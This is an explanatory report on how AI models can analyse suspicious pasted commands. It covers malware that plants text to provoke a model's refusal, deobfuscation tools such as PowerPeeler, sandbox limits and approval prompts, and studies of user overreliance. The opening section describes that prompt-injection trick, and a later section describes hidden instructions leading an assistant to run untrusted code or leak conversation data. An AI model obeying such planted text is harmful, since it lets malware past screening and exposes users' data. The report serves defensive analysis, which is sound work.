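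A refusal at that point helps the attacker. If a company uses a model to screen files and its software treats "no problem reported" as a pass, a refusal could let the malware through. In a chat, the user might ask about a supposed disk cleaner and receive a refusal about some unrelated forbidden subject, which would confuse them and fail to tell them that the script installs malware.

The assistant can avoid this mistake by treating the planted text as untrusted, as OpenAI's rules require. The user asked what the script does and didn't ask for anything mentioned in its comments, so the assistant can analyse the rest of the script and warn the user that the planted text, like a comment vouching for the script, is a sign of danger.

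Some models already do this. In a small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), planted text of this kind never stopped Claude Opus 4.6 in seven tests, though the model did refuse to analyse some readable malware. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, the trick is likely to work mainly on simple systems that give a model the beginning of a file without marking it as untrusted, and conventional malware detection still works.

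Marking the file helps but isn't a complete defence. WeLiveSecurity explains that language models process instructions and untrusted material together, with no dependable boundary between them. A safety classifier could also react to the planted text even if the main model ignores it. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, Markovic (2026) reports that Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for AI, recommends combining AI with other methods, including sandboxes and records of known threats. He adds that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

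A developer can also decide in advance what happens when an analysis stops early. Software that screens files should record a refusal as an unfinished check and send the file to another tool or a person. When a safeguard blocks an explanation in a chat, the developer should show a message written with potential victims in mind. The message could tell users that nobody has checked the command and that they shouldn't run it. It could also tell anyone who has already run it to use a different device to contact their employer's IT staff or another trusted expert for help.

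## Should the assistant run the command in a sandbox?

An assistant should decode a command with an ordinary program whenever it can, because decoding doesn't run any of the command. Running the command can reveal more, but this requires a disposable machine that holds none of the user's data, and a run in which nothing bad happens is only weak evidence that the command is safe. An assistant shouldn't run a suspicious command on the user's own computer to find out what it does.

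### Three levels of action

| Action | What runs | What it can reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Only the decoding program | Text behind a standard encoding such as Base64 | Running the command by mistake |
| Recovering hidden text | The steps that undo the obfuscation, and sometimes much of the script | Text that the script assembles as it runs | Harmful steps may run too |
| A full run | The whole command, including anything it downloads | Files changed, addresses contacted, programs installed | Harm to people and computers outside the sandbox |

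The assistant can read a simple Base64 string by decoding it, but decoding doesn't help with text that a script assembles by its own logic. Even the best models in Kim and colleagues' study struggled to recover such text. Running the steps that assemble the text can recover it. Only a full run shows what happens after the command contacts another computer.

An assistant can usually stop analyzing a command once it knows enough to advise the user. If a command came from a fake CAPTCHA and decodes to a line that downloads a script, the assistant can already tell the user not to run it. Running it in a sandbox might identify the malware, which would matter to an investigator or to someone who has already run the command, but it wouldn't change the advice to anyone else.

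### Letting a script undo its own obfuscation

An obfuscated PowerShell script has to turn each obfuscated piece back into code PowerShell understands before PowerShell can run it. *Effective and Light-Weight Deobfuscation and Semantic-Aware Attack Detection for PowerShell Scripts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a deobfuscator that uses this fact and runs only selected parts of a script.

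The tool starts from the script's syntax tree, which divides the script into statements and the statements into smaller expressions. A classifier picks out the branches that look obfuscated. The tool then runs those branches, starting with the smallest, and replaces each one with its result.

Deobfuscating a script took less than half a second on average, for scripts averaging 5.4 kilobytes. Deobfuscation raised the scripts' similarity to the originals from 0.5% to about 80%. Security products also recognised far more of the malicious scripts afterwards. For example, Windows Defender's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 75%. An assistant that recovers the hidden text can therefore both read it and pass it to conventional security software.

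Running pieces of a script separately can fail because some pieces may depend on earlier ones. If a loop changes a value 20 times before the script uses it, a tool that runs only the last expression will get the wrong answer.

The 2019 tool could also run more than its user expected. Researchers later tested it on a command that downloaded a harmless script, which printed "hello". The tool's output included "hello" because it had downloaded and run the script. It would have run a malicious script in the same way.

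### How PowerPeeler works

That test comes from *PowerPeeler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a different team whose first author is also called Li. The PowerPeeler tool is a modified version of PowerShell that runs the whole script, so every piece has the values it depends on. It blocks certain commands, including ones that download files or restart the computer.

Suppose a script stores `hel` under the name `$start`, and a later line reads `$word = $start + 'lo'`. PowerPeeler handles it in four steps:

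1. It builds the syntax tree, in which `$start + 'lo'` is one branch.
2. PowerShell translates the tree into instructions, the small operations it carries out. PowerPeeler records which instruction came from which branch.
3. It runs the script and saves the result of each instruction. The instruction that joins the two pieces produces `hello`.
4. It converts the result to text and puts it in place of the branch, so the line becomes `$word = 'hello'`.

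Some scripts build a string and then run it as new PowerShell code. PowerPeeler makes a syntax tree for the new code and repeats the process, so it can remove several layers of obfuscation in one run.

PowerPeeler also leaves some code unchanged. If an expression in a loop gives a different result each time, no single result could replace it, so PowerPeeler keeps the original code. If an expression needs a file from a blocked download, PowerPeeler gives it a placeholder value and doesn't change any code that depends on the placeholder. The reader can then see that the script needed a file whose contents are unknown.

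### How well it worked

Li and colleagues collected about 1.7 million malicious PowerShell samples from 2023, mostly from a security company. After removing duplicates and unsuitable samples, they had 4,264 obfuscated script files and 381 obfuscated command lines. The command lines are much closer to what people paste into a chat, averaging 1.8 kilobytes compared with 524 kilobytes for the script files.

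The team compared PowerPeeler with five other deobfuscators, including the 2019 tool, and with GPT-4. Each tool had two minutes per sample and ran on a clean Windows 10 virtual machine (a simulated computer) that they reset afterwards.

The real samples had no readable originals to compare against, so the researchers measured correctness on 100 readable scripts, half of them malicious. They obfuscated 80 of these twice and 20 three times, then judged by hand whether each tool had recovered what the original script was meant to do. For the 381 real command lines, they counted the IP addresses, web addresses, file paths and Windows registry keys (entries in the system's settings database) in each tool's output. The command lines showed only 26 of these before deobfuscation.

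| Tool | Correct, out of 100 scripts | Items in the output for 381 command lines |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPeeler | 95 | 433 |
| Invoke-Deobfuscation | 46 | 285 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 308 |
| The 2019 tool | 15 | 37 |
| PowerDecode | 4 | 305 |
| PSDecode | 2 | 42 |
| PowerDrive | 0 | 15 |

The first column is the better measure of accuracy. The second counts anything that looks like an address, a path or a key, correct or not, so some of GPT-4's 308 may be invented.

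The comparison used the late 2023 version of GPT-4, without tools. A current model would probably do better, and one that can run code could do some of what PowerPeeler does. So the comparison is good evidence that running a script recovered more than having a model read it at the time, but it doesn't show how much better PowerPeeler would do than an assistant from late 2026.

The team also ran the original and cleaned-up versions and compared their calls to 179 system functions to check whether they behaved the same way. All but about one of PowerPeeler's 374 valid results for command lines matched, compared with 79% of GPT-4's 334.

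PowerPeeler's five failures in the correctness test came partly from replacing too much. One original line wrote to a file, and PowerPeeler replaced the whole line with the number 1. Someone who read only the cleaned-up script wouldn't know about the file. An assistant using such a tool should compare the tool's output with the original before describing what the command does.

PowerPeeler also recovers only the parts of a script that run. If a script does one thing on a company computer and another at home, PowerPeeler recovers whichever part ran on the test machine. Li and colleagues left out scripts that needed a key from somewhere else. PowerPeeler produced no usable result for about one in six of the long script files, because it ran out of time or the script crashed or froze. Combining it with Invoke-Deobfuscation, which mostly reads the code, recovered at least 12% more addresses and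 similar items.

An assistant would need a different tool for the Mac lures, because PowerPeeler handles only PowerShell. The assistant would also need a disposable machine, because PowerPeeler blocks only some commands, and the rest of the script still runs and can change files.

### Why a quiet run is weak evidence of safety

If a command starts collecting saved passwords in a sandbox, that is strong evidence of an attack. If nothing happens, the command may be harmless, but an attack can also do nothing in a sandbox for ordinary reasons.

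The attacker's server may be offline or the file may have been removed, in which case the command does nothing until the download is available again. The server may also respond differently at another time or to another visitor, as in the PasteSwitch operation.

The effect may also depend on the user's system. An infostealer that looks for cryptocurrency wallets won't find any on an empty machine. A command written for a Mac may stop on a Linux machine when it tries to run a program that only Macs have.

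The sandbox's own restrictions can have the same effect, so a safer sandbox may give weaker evidence. For example, blocking internet access protects other people, but if the command only downloads a script, it also prevents all the behavior the user wanted to know about.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of every 1,000 pasted commands are malicious, and that a full sandbox run exposes 60% of those and never flags a harmless one. Of the 820 commands that aren't flagged, 120 are malicious, so the chance that an unflagged command is malicious is about 15%, down from 30% before the run. If blocking the internet cuts the share of malicious commands exposed to 10%, then 270 of the 970 unflagged commands are malicious, or about 28%, and the user learns almost nothing when a command isn't flagged.

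If a command appears to do nothing in a sandbox, the assistant can still tell the user what the sandbox blocked. According to Anthropic, when the sandbox in its coding tool, Claude Code, blocks a connection, the result includes the name of the site the command tried to reach. The assistant can then report that the command tried to download something from that address and the sandbox stopped it, instead of saying that nothing happened.

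A command that does a lot in a sandbox isn't necessarily malicious. Homebrew's installer downloads files, creates folders and asks for administrator access, and some malware does all three. The assistant still has to judge whether those actions fit what the user was trying to install.

### Side effects outside the sandbox

A disposable machine protects the user's files, but a command that can reach the internet can still affect other computers. For example, it can contact the attacker's server, which may show the attacker that someone has run the command. If each victim received a different address, the request may also show which victim's command was run. Li and colleagues excluded downloads from their main tests partly because of security risks and ethical problems.

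The command may also contain a secret, since administrators sometimes put a password or an access key in a command. Running the command sends that secret wherever the command directs. An access key also works from inside a sandbox, so if the command uses one to delete a company's cloud server, running it there will delete the real server, and discarding the sandbox won't restore it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists web requests that contain sensitive user data as side effects. In one example, a user mentions their Social Security number while asking about a tax credit, and the assistant finds a site with instructions to put the number in a web address. The assistant should look for a better source instead. Likewise, before looking up an address found in a decoded command, the assistant should remove any part that might be a password or identify the user.

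Third parties can also suffer if a command sends spam or attacks another website from the sandbox. OpenAI asks the assistant to avoid disrupting non-users as well as users, and to act as if side effects are real even when it is probably in a simulation. This is a sensible rule for sandboxes, since an assistant could easily treat being in one as permission to try anything. OpenAI added the rule in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions for users, according to its release notes.

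Running the command in a sandbox could still expose private information in the conversation. Claude's chat app can run code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that hidden instructions in a file or website could trick Claude into running untrusted code there, or into sending out data from the conversation and connected accounts. Data could still get out with the container's internet access turned off, because connections to other services through MCP, a standard for linking assistants to outside tools, continue to work. A user who wants Claude to examine a suspicious command should start a new chat with no private files or connected accounts.

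### The user's own computer

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run commands in a terminal on the user's computer, with access to real files and accounts. In its advice to developers, OpenAI says that an assistant should treat such a terminal differently from a disposable sandbox, and that developers should give the assistant enough information about each tool to judge the possible side effects. The terminal and the sandbox may accept the same commands and return similar text, so an assistant may not know which it has unless the developer tells it.

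Claude Code can sandbox commands on the user's computer, but the sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. With the sandbox on, commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and by default Claude Code asks the user before a command connects to a new site. Anthropic says the sandbox "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". Sandboxed commands can still read files in the user's home folder unless the user changes the settings, so an infostealer might find passwords there even if it couldn't send them anywhere.

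A command may also end up running outside the sandbox, because Claude may retry it without the restrictions if it fails. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry, but someone testing a suspicious command could easily mistake the approval request for a routine technical fix. A rule the user set earlier for similar commands can also approve the retry automatically.

Approval prompts don't solve the problem for someone who can't read the command, because they still have to judge what they pasted into the assistant for help judging. A prompt such as "Allow a connection to this site?" is only slightly easier to answer if they have never heard of the site. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews commands instead of the user, but that model may also lack information about where a command came from.

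Anthropic advises running scripts in virtual machines, especially when the scripts interact with outside websites. An agent on the user's computer can decode a pasted command with an ordinary program, but if it thinks it needs to run the command, it should do so on a separate machine.

### What current assistants could do

The table shows the default settings for products from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is based on Anthropic's documentation from August to November 2026 and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June. Some defaults may have changed since.

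| Product | Where commands run | Internet access | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat app, individual plans | A container at Anthropic | Approved software sources and a few other sites | Can stop Claude or turn the feature off |
| Claude Code on a computer | The user's computer, with the sandbox off | Available, though Manual mode asks before commands that fetch web content | In Manual mode, approves commands that could change the system |
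| Claude Code in the cloud | A virtual machine at Anthropic | Limited | Can turn it off or allow specific sites |
| Codex on a computer | The user's computer, in a sandbox | Off | Approves going online or editing files outside the project |
| Codex in the cloud | A container at OpenAI | Off once setup is finished | Can turn it on |

All five can decode a Base64 string with an ordinary program and no internet access. Claude's chat app offers this on free accounts, so the people most likely to need it can use it.

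The cloud products are the best place to recover hidden text, because a script that does damage there won't reach the user's files. Before the agent starts work, Codex's cloud version also removes any passwords and keys that the user stored for setup. PowerPeeler's code is public and runs on Linux, but it's hosted on Gitee, a Chinese site that Claude's chat container can't reach by default. A user would have to upload it, which few people with one suspicious command would do. A developer could instead install such a tool in the container beforehand.

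A full run is possible in the same places, but the default settings limit what it shows. For example, Homebrew's installer command downloads its script from raw.githubusercontent.com, which isn't on Anthropic's list of approved sites for the chat container, although github.com is. If Claude ran the command there, the download would probably fail and the user would learn nothing about the script. Claude might still be able to read the script through a separate web tool, which would be safer than running it.

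Organisations can loosen these limits. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can let Claude's container reach almost the whole internet, which Anthropic calls the riskiest option. Codex users can turn on internet access for a cloud environment or limit it to certain sites. On a computer, Codex also has a setting that removes the sandbox, which OpenAI's *Permissions* reserves for users who deliberately want such broad access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a more cautious policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

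More internet access would make a full run more informative, but it would also allow the side effects that the limits exist to prevent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because a program that escapes one restriction can then get around the other. A general-purpose container for making spreadsheets and testing code isn't designed for full runs, but a company that wanted to offer them could build a separate service with Windows and Mac machines, no user data and close monitoring of every connection.

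Developers who build their own assistants must also decide whether to run the command in a sandbox. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how OpenAI's API can give a model a computer environment, and mentions network access as one of the practical problems. Someone using the Gemini or ChatGPT app should find out where a command would run and what it could access before asking the assistant to run it. If the assistant can't answer those questions, it should decode the command without running it.

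## Do people act more safely after reading an assistant's explanation?

An assistant's explanation protects a user only if it affects what they do with the command. Experiments on phishing suggest that a correct explanation can help people recognise an attack, while a wrong reassurance can leave them worse off than no advice. Most of the evidence comes from emails, websites and exam questions. The closest study on shell commands collected people's opinions of the explanations and didn't test what they would do.

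### Students' ratings of command explanations

Deng and colleagues asked 52 computer science students to judge explanations from Raconteur, their specialised command explainer, and from three general models, including GPT-4. About 35% described their shell skills as elementary (generally up to three years of experience), 38% as intermediate and 27% as advanced (more than seven years). Even the beginners therefore probably knew more than many people who paste a command into a chat.

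The main questions covered 20 malicious and 20 benign commands. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated how well each explanation helped them understand the command's details, understand its intent and decide whether it was malicious. They also rated the explanations' correctness against a reference answer. In 12 more questions, they chose between two explanations and gave their reasons.

Raconteur received the highest ratings for malicious commands, but GPT-4 scored slightly higher on detail and correctness for benign ones. The students preferred detailed, clearly structured explanations and valued explicit warnings that a command was malicious.

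These ratings don't show whether anyone would have run the commands, because the students never had to make that decision. They rated how much an explanation helped them spot malicious commands, but a student could give a high rating to a clear, well-organised explanation that missed an attack. The correctness ratings are less open to this problem, but only because the students had a reference answer, which someone asking about a real command doesn't have.

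### Explanations in phishing warnings

In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour as well as opinions. They told participants that the study was a test of a new email program. Clicking a phishing link brought up a warning with an explanation, a button to go back and a less prominent link to continue. They compared 600 people who saw explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 with 150 people from an earlier study who saw explanations written by researchers.

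When the explanations pointed out an email's suspicious features, people continued to the phishing site after 7.5% of Claude's warnings and 14.6% of Llama's. Llama's rate was the highest of any group, even though people rated its warnings as easier to understand than the handwritten ones. The differences between individual groups weren't statistically significant, so Llama's text may not have been worse. But the result is a good reason not to treat a high clarity rating as evidence of safer behaviour.

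Cau and colleagues' experiment had 150 people in each group, and an experiment of that size can easily miss a difference that matters. The study therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that AI-written explanations can protect people as effectively as handwritten ones.

The inbox also contained a harmless email that triggered a warning by mistake. People continued after only 10% to 14% of these false alarms, depending on the group, which is about as often as they ignored correct warnings. The explanations apparently did little to help them recognize the mistake. People testing an email program had little need to visit the site, so someone who really wants Homebrew might be harder to deter. Still, if an assistant wrongly calls an ordinary installer malicious, many people may well decide not to run the installer.

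About three-quarters of people thought the warning meant they should not continue, while roughly a fifth thought it meant only that they should be careful. In several groups, those who understood it as an instruction not to continue were much less likely to continue. Some people may have remembered a milder warning because they had already ignored it, so this doesn't prove that the wording changed their behaviour. But an assistant that recognises an attack risks little by writing "Don't run this command" instead of "Be careful with this command".

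An explanation may also help people recognise later attacks. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) tested this with 150 people. Half saw warnings with explanations for four phishing sites, and half saw generic warnings for the same sites. Everyone then judged eight other sites without warnings. The percentages below combine the published results for individual sites.

| Result | After explained warnings | After generic warnings |
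|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites judged correctly, out of 8 | 6.44 | 5.16 |
| Phishing sites judged correctly | 87% | 60% |
| Genuine sites judged correctly | 74% | 65% |

The difference for genuine sites wasn't statistically significant. The researchers chose new phishing sites with the same kinds of suspicious features as those in the warnings, so people who had read the explanations were well prepared for the test. ClickFix pages also share features, such as a fake CAPTCHA with instructions for pasting, so an assistant might be able to teach people to recognise them in a similar way.

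The least skilled people seemed to benefit most. They averaged 6.8 correct answers after explained warnings and 5.0 after generic ones, while the most skilled did about equally well with either. However, the published averages imply that people with intermediate skills did worse than the least skilled with both kinds of warning, which is odd enough to make the breakdown by skill unreliable.

Explanations can't help much when people already do well without them. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) asked 78 people to judge eight chats, half of them scams. People who saw an AI explanation were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for those who didn't.

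In another experiment in the study, participants had more room to improve. They saw what a scammer might write next and a score for how likely the chat was to be a scam. Accuracy on a fake job offer rose from 64% to 95%. The researchers had set the scores by hand and made sure they were right, so people could have succeeded just by following them. An opaque command is more like the job offer than the easy chats, because most people can't judge it by themselves. An assistant could therefore help them a lot, but it could also mislead them.

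### When the AI is wrong

Overreliance means acting on an assistant's wrong answer. Experiments can measure it only if some of the AI's answers are wrong, so the phishing and scam studies in which the AI's advice was always correct could not measure it.

The most relevant evidence comes from Microsoft's test of its own phishing tool. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 security analysts classify real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the tool's verdict and a short justification. The tool had classified every email correctly, so Bono made some verdicts wrong and gave them plausible justifications. The table compares the errors of analysts who saw the verdicts with those of analysts who worked without AI.

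| The email was | The AI's verdict | Analysts' errors without AI | Analysts' errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 17% | 46% |

The tool helped analysts a lot when it correctly cleared a harmless email. But when it wrongly cleared a malicious one, they missed the attack nearly three times as often as analysts without AI. The analysts were professionals who could examine each email's links and attachments and earned more for correct answers. Someone who can't read a command is much less likely to catch the same kind of mistake.

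The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each analyst saw only one malicious email that the AI had wrongly cleared, so the last row compares about 9 misses among 52 people with about 26 among 56. Bono had told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which gave them good reason to trust those verdicts. The analysts with AI also saw the emails in a different order, with most of the malicious ones first, so they may have expected the rest to be harmless by the time they reached the wrongly cleared one.

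The tool's wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts weren't simply accepting that the emails it flagged were malicious. However, analysts without AI already misjudged almost half of the wrongly flagged emails, and a test of this size could miss a moderate effect. Cau and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary people do follow false alarms.

Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice some of them received. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

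### Do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

An explanation could help people find a mistake, but it could also make the mistake more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right. Their experiment used older AI systems, which didn't write fluent explanations in ordinary language.

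Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. They gave high school graduates maths and science problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them extra for judging the answers correctly. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve themselves, much as a command is too hard for a beginner to read. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The third column below is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

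| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 52% | 56% |

The argument in favour of the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 5, so Palod and colleagues seem a little too harsh in calling one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. But the argument didn't help people reject wrong answers, and rejecting them matters most when a wrong answer could lead someone to run malware.

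People accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown arguments on both sides. The evidence is thin, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and the improvement over showing the answer alone was about six judgments.

An assistant could use the two-sided format when the evidence about a command is mixed. For a command from an unfamiliar installation guide, it could list which features fit an ordinary installer and which fit an attack. It shouldn't invent a defence for a command from a fake CAPTCHA for balance, because that would weaken a correct warning.

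*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they noticed contradictions in the explanation. Providing sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

### What a beginner can check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the benefit, which helps explain why explanations sometimes reduce overreliance instead of increasing it. In the experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when a task was hard to do without them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn more money for doing the task properly.

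A line-by-line explanation of a command is hard for beginners to check, because they would have to learn what each program and option does. But they can easily check whether a web page asked them to paste the command. An explanation that begins with this fact might therefore protect them better than a more complete account of the code. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested it with commands. The table gives some examples.

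| Statement in the explanation | How a beginner could check it | What the check would show |
|---|---|---|
| "The page told you to paste this to prove you're human" | Recall what the page asked for | The command is almost certainly part of an attack |
| "This is the command on Homebrew's home page" | Type Homebrew's address and compare the two | Whether it is Homebrew's own command |
| "This downloads a script from the address below" | Find the address in the decoded text | Where the script comes from, but not what it does |
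| "The `-L` option makes `curl` follow redirects" | Look it up in the manual | Very little about whether the command is harmful |

A fact that is easy to check can still mislead, as when a fake installation guide has a genuine claude.ai address. The assistant has to choose facts that would differ between an attack and an ordinary installation.

The assistant should also put those facts in the answer itself. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. But the study cites earlier research in which few people opened the sources behind an AI's answer. A user may never follow a link to a security report, so the assistant should state the relevant finding and link to the report.

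Some users won't check what an assistant tells them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, describes a study in which 77 people used a model that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. People who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. A person who pastes a command and asks "What does this do?" may already be unsure about it, and a smooth explanation could lead them to drop that doubt without giving them a good reason to.

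Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note in *Who's the Leader?* that beginners have trouble verifying an AI's output, and distinguish users who direct the model from those who let it direct them. They watched only eight people, all fixing machine learning code with ChatGPT, so the study is more useful for describing this behaviour than for estimating how common it is.

Understanding also matters when people have to do something more complicated than closing a web page. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), ten people followed guides for fixing security problems with OpenClaw, an AI agent. Six of the seven who said they understood the guides completed every fix. The three who found the guides confusing made some improvements, but none completed every fix. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it suggests that someone who has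 already run a malicious command needs clear instructions more than a technical explanation of the command.

### Expressing uncertainty

An assistant can also try to prevent overreliance by admitting what it doesn't know. *Show me the evidence* cites a 2024 study by Kim and others (not the team that tested models on malicious scripts) that found communicating uncertainty reduced overreliance. In related studies, it also helped people notice unreliable advice and think more carefully. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same encouraging results for uncertainty, but says that findings on explanations in general conflict.

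A standard disclaimer seems much less useful. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases. Students chose between two diagnoses, then saw advice arguing for the other one. They were told the advice came from ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the advice came with the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and 15.3% of the time without it.

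The students rarely followed the advice either way, so the notice had little overreliance to reduce. It might have more effect on people who trust the assistant more. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so changing a diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. But TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a broader research review also found warning labels to be a weak safeguard.

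The notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help users tell which answers are wrong. Telling the user which part of the command the assistant couldn't read should be more useful, though these studies didn't compare the two for commands.

### Warnings when people paste

Software can also warn users when they paste a command, including those who never ask an assistant. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two kinds of alert. A general paste warning, introduced with macOS 26.4, has a Paste Anyway button for people who are certain they trust the source. A second alert appears when macOS detects known malware in a command or script and blocks it. Apple doesn't mention a Paste Anyway button for this alert.

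Browsers can step in earlier, when the text reaches the clipboard. In July 2026, Opera introduced protection against malicious clipboard attacks, including ClickFix (Dent, 2026, *Opera's new security feature stops copy paste attacks from malicious websites*). On October 20, 2026, Google announced that Chrome's Enhanced Protection setting would check the safety of text that users copy and warn them before they run a dangerous command, according to the Japanese technology site ソフトアンテナ (2026, *Chromeが「コピペ詐欺」対策を強化 危険なコマンド実行前に警告へ*).

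Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* gives the public a simpler rule: never paste unknown commands from an online tutorial into a terminal. A beginner can follow this without understanding the command. But it rules out many genuine installation guides, so people who need the software will have to break the rule or find someone who can judge the command.

Apple doesn't report how many people click Paste Anyway, or how many of them were pasting malware. Earlier studies of other warnings, reviewed by Cau and colleagues, found that warnings that interrupt people work better than passive banners, and Apple's alert does interrupt. But people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. In Cau and colleagues' own experiment, people who found the warning familiar were more likely to click through it in several of the groups. Apple doesn't show its general alert to regular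 Terminal users, which may help, since they would see it most often and usually for harmless commands.

An assistant's explanation could also make Apple's alert less effective. On the alert's support page, Apple tells people not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from. Someone who has just read a confident explanation may feel certain of both, even though the assistant has only read the text and doesn't know its source. If the user mentions that their Mac showed the general alert, the assistant should explain that the alert doesn't depend on the command's content and ask where the command came from. If the Mac reported known malware, the assistant should tell the user not to run the command and shouldn't help them bypass the block. If the user thinks the Mac blocked a genuine website by mistake, they can report the error to Apple.

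## When may the assistant say that a command is safe?

An assistant can say that a command is safe if it has read everything the command will run and has good reason to trust where the command came from. Many installation commands fail this test because they download a script that the assistant hasn't seen. The assistant can still explain those commands and help the user check their source.

### Why the source of a command matters

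Suppose an assistant misses 10% of malicious commands and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, which is close to how Llama 3.3 did on Wang and colleagues' PowerShell scripts. When this assistant judges a command harmless, the command may still be malicious. The chance of that depends on how common attacks are among commands from the same source. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

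Chance of an attack after a "harmless" verdict = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Here p is the share of commands from that source that are malicious, m is the missed attack rate and f is the false alarm rate. The top of the fraction counts the attacks that the assistant judges harmless, and the bottom counts everything that it judges harmless.

Suppose a source supplies 1,000 commands and half are malicious. The assistant misses 50 of the 500 attacks. It also wrongly flags 15 of the 500 harmless commands and clears the other 485. It has then judged 535 commands harmless, and 50 of those, about 9%, are attacks.

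| Share of commands that are malicious | Chance of an attack after a "harmless" verdict | Chance of an attack after a "malicious" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 50% | 9% | 97% |
| 90% | 48% | 99.6% |

The shares in the first column are assumptions. The lowest might suit commands from software companies' own manuals, and the highest might suit commands from pop-up windows, but the incident reports don't give the real figures.

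At these error rates, a "harmless" verdict always divides the odds of an attack by about ten, so odds of nine to one end up close to even. A more accurate model would help, but to bring the remaining risk down to 1% when nine in ten commands are attacks, it could miss only about one attack in 900. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's error rates are the same for every source. Skilled attackers try to make their commands look ordinary, so the assistant may miss more of theirs.

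In security, people commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore how common attacks are. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems because real intrusions are so rare. As attacks become more common, alarms become more reliable and assurances of safety become less reliable.

An assistant should find out where a command came from before calling it safe. A command from a familiar website can still be unsafe. NCSC Switzerland's *Increase in compromised websites with fake CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that attackers have taken over more than 100,000 websites worldwide to show visitors fake CAPTCHAs. The assistant may learn more from the page's instructions to the user than from who owns the page.

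### Conditions for a limited assurance

The assistant can reasonably call a command safe when it meets four conditions:

1. An ordinary program has decoded all of the text, and no part remains unreadable.
2. The command doesn't download or run anything that the assistant hasn't seen.
3. The assistant has listed the command's effects, including any files or settings it changes.
4. The command matches the publisher's own documentation.

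The command `df -h`, which shows how much space is left on each disk, meets all four conditions. It has no publisher in the usual sense, so the assistant would compare it with the manual for `df`.

An assurance that a command is safe covers only the text the user pasted and the effects the assistant listed. A command that deletes a folder may do what the manual describes and still destroy photos the user wanted. Listing the effects gives the user a chance to notice this.

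The assistant should find the publisher's real documentation independently, because attackers copy installation pages. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude Code install pages hit Windows and Mac users with infostealers* (2026) describes copies of the installation page for Anthropic's coding tool that changed only the address in the command. A user who compared the command with the fake page would have found that they matched. The assistant should compare the whole command with the one on the real page, including every character of the address. If anyone can publish on the site, its name proves little. Homebrew's script, for example, comes from a GitHub address that hosts files for millions of other people, so the assistant also has to check that the rest of the address points to Homebrew's own files.

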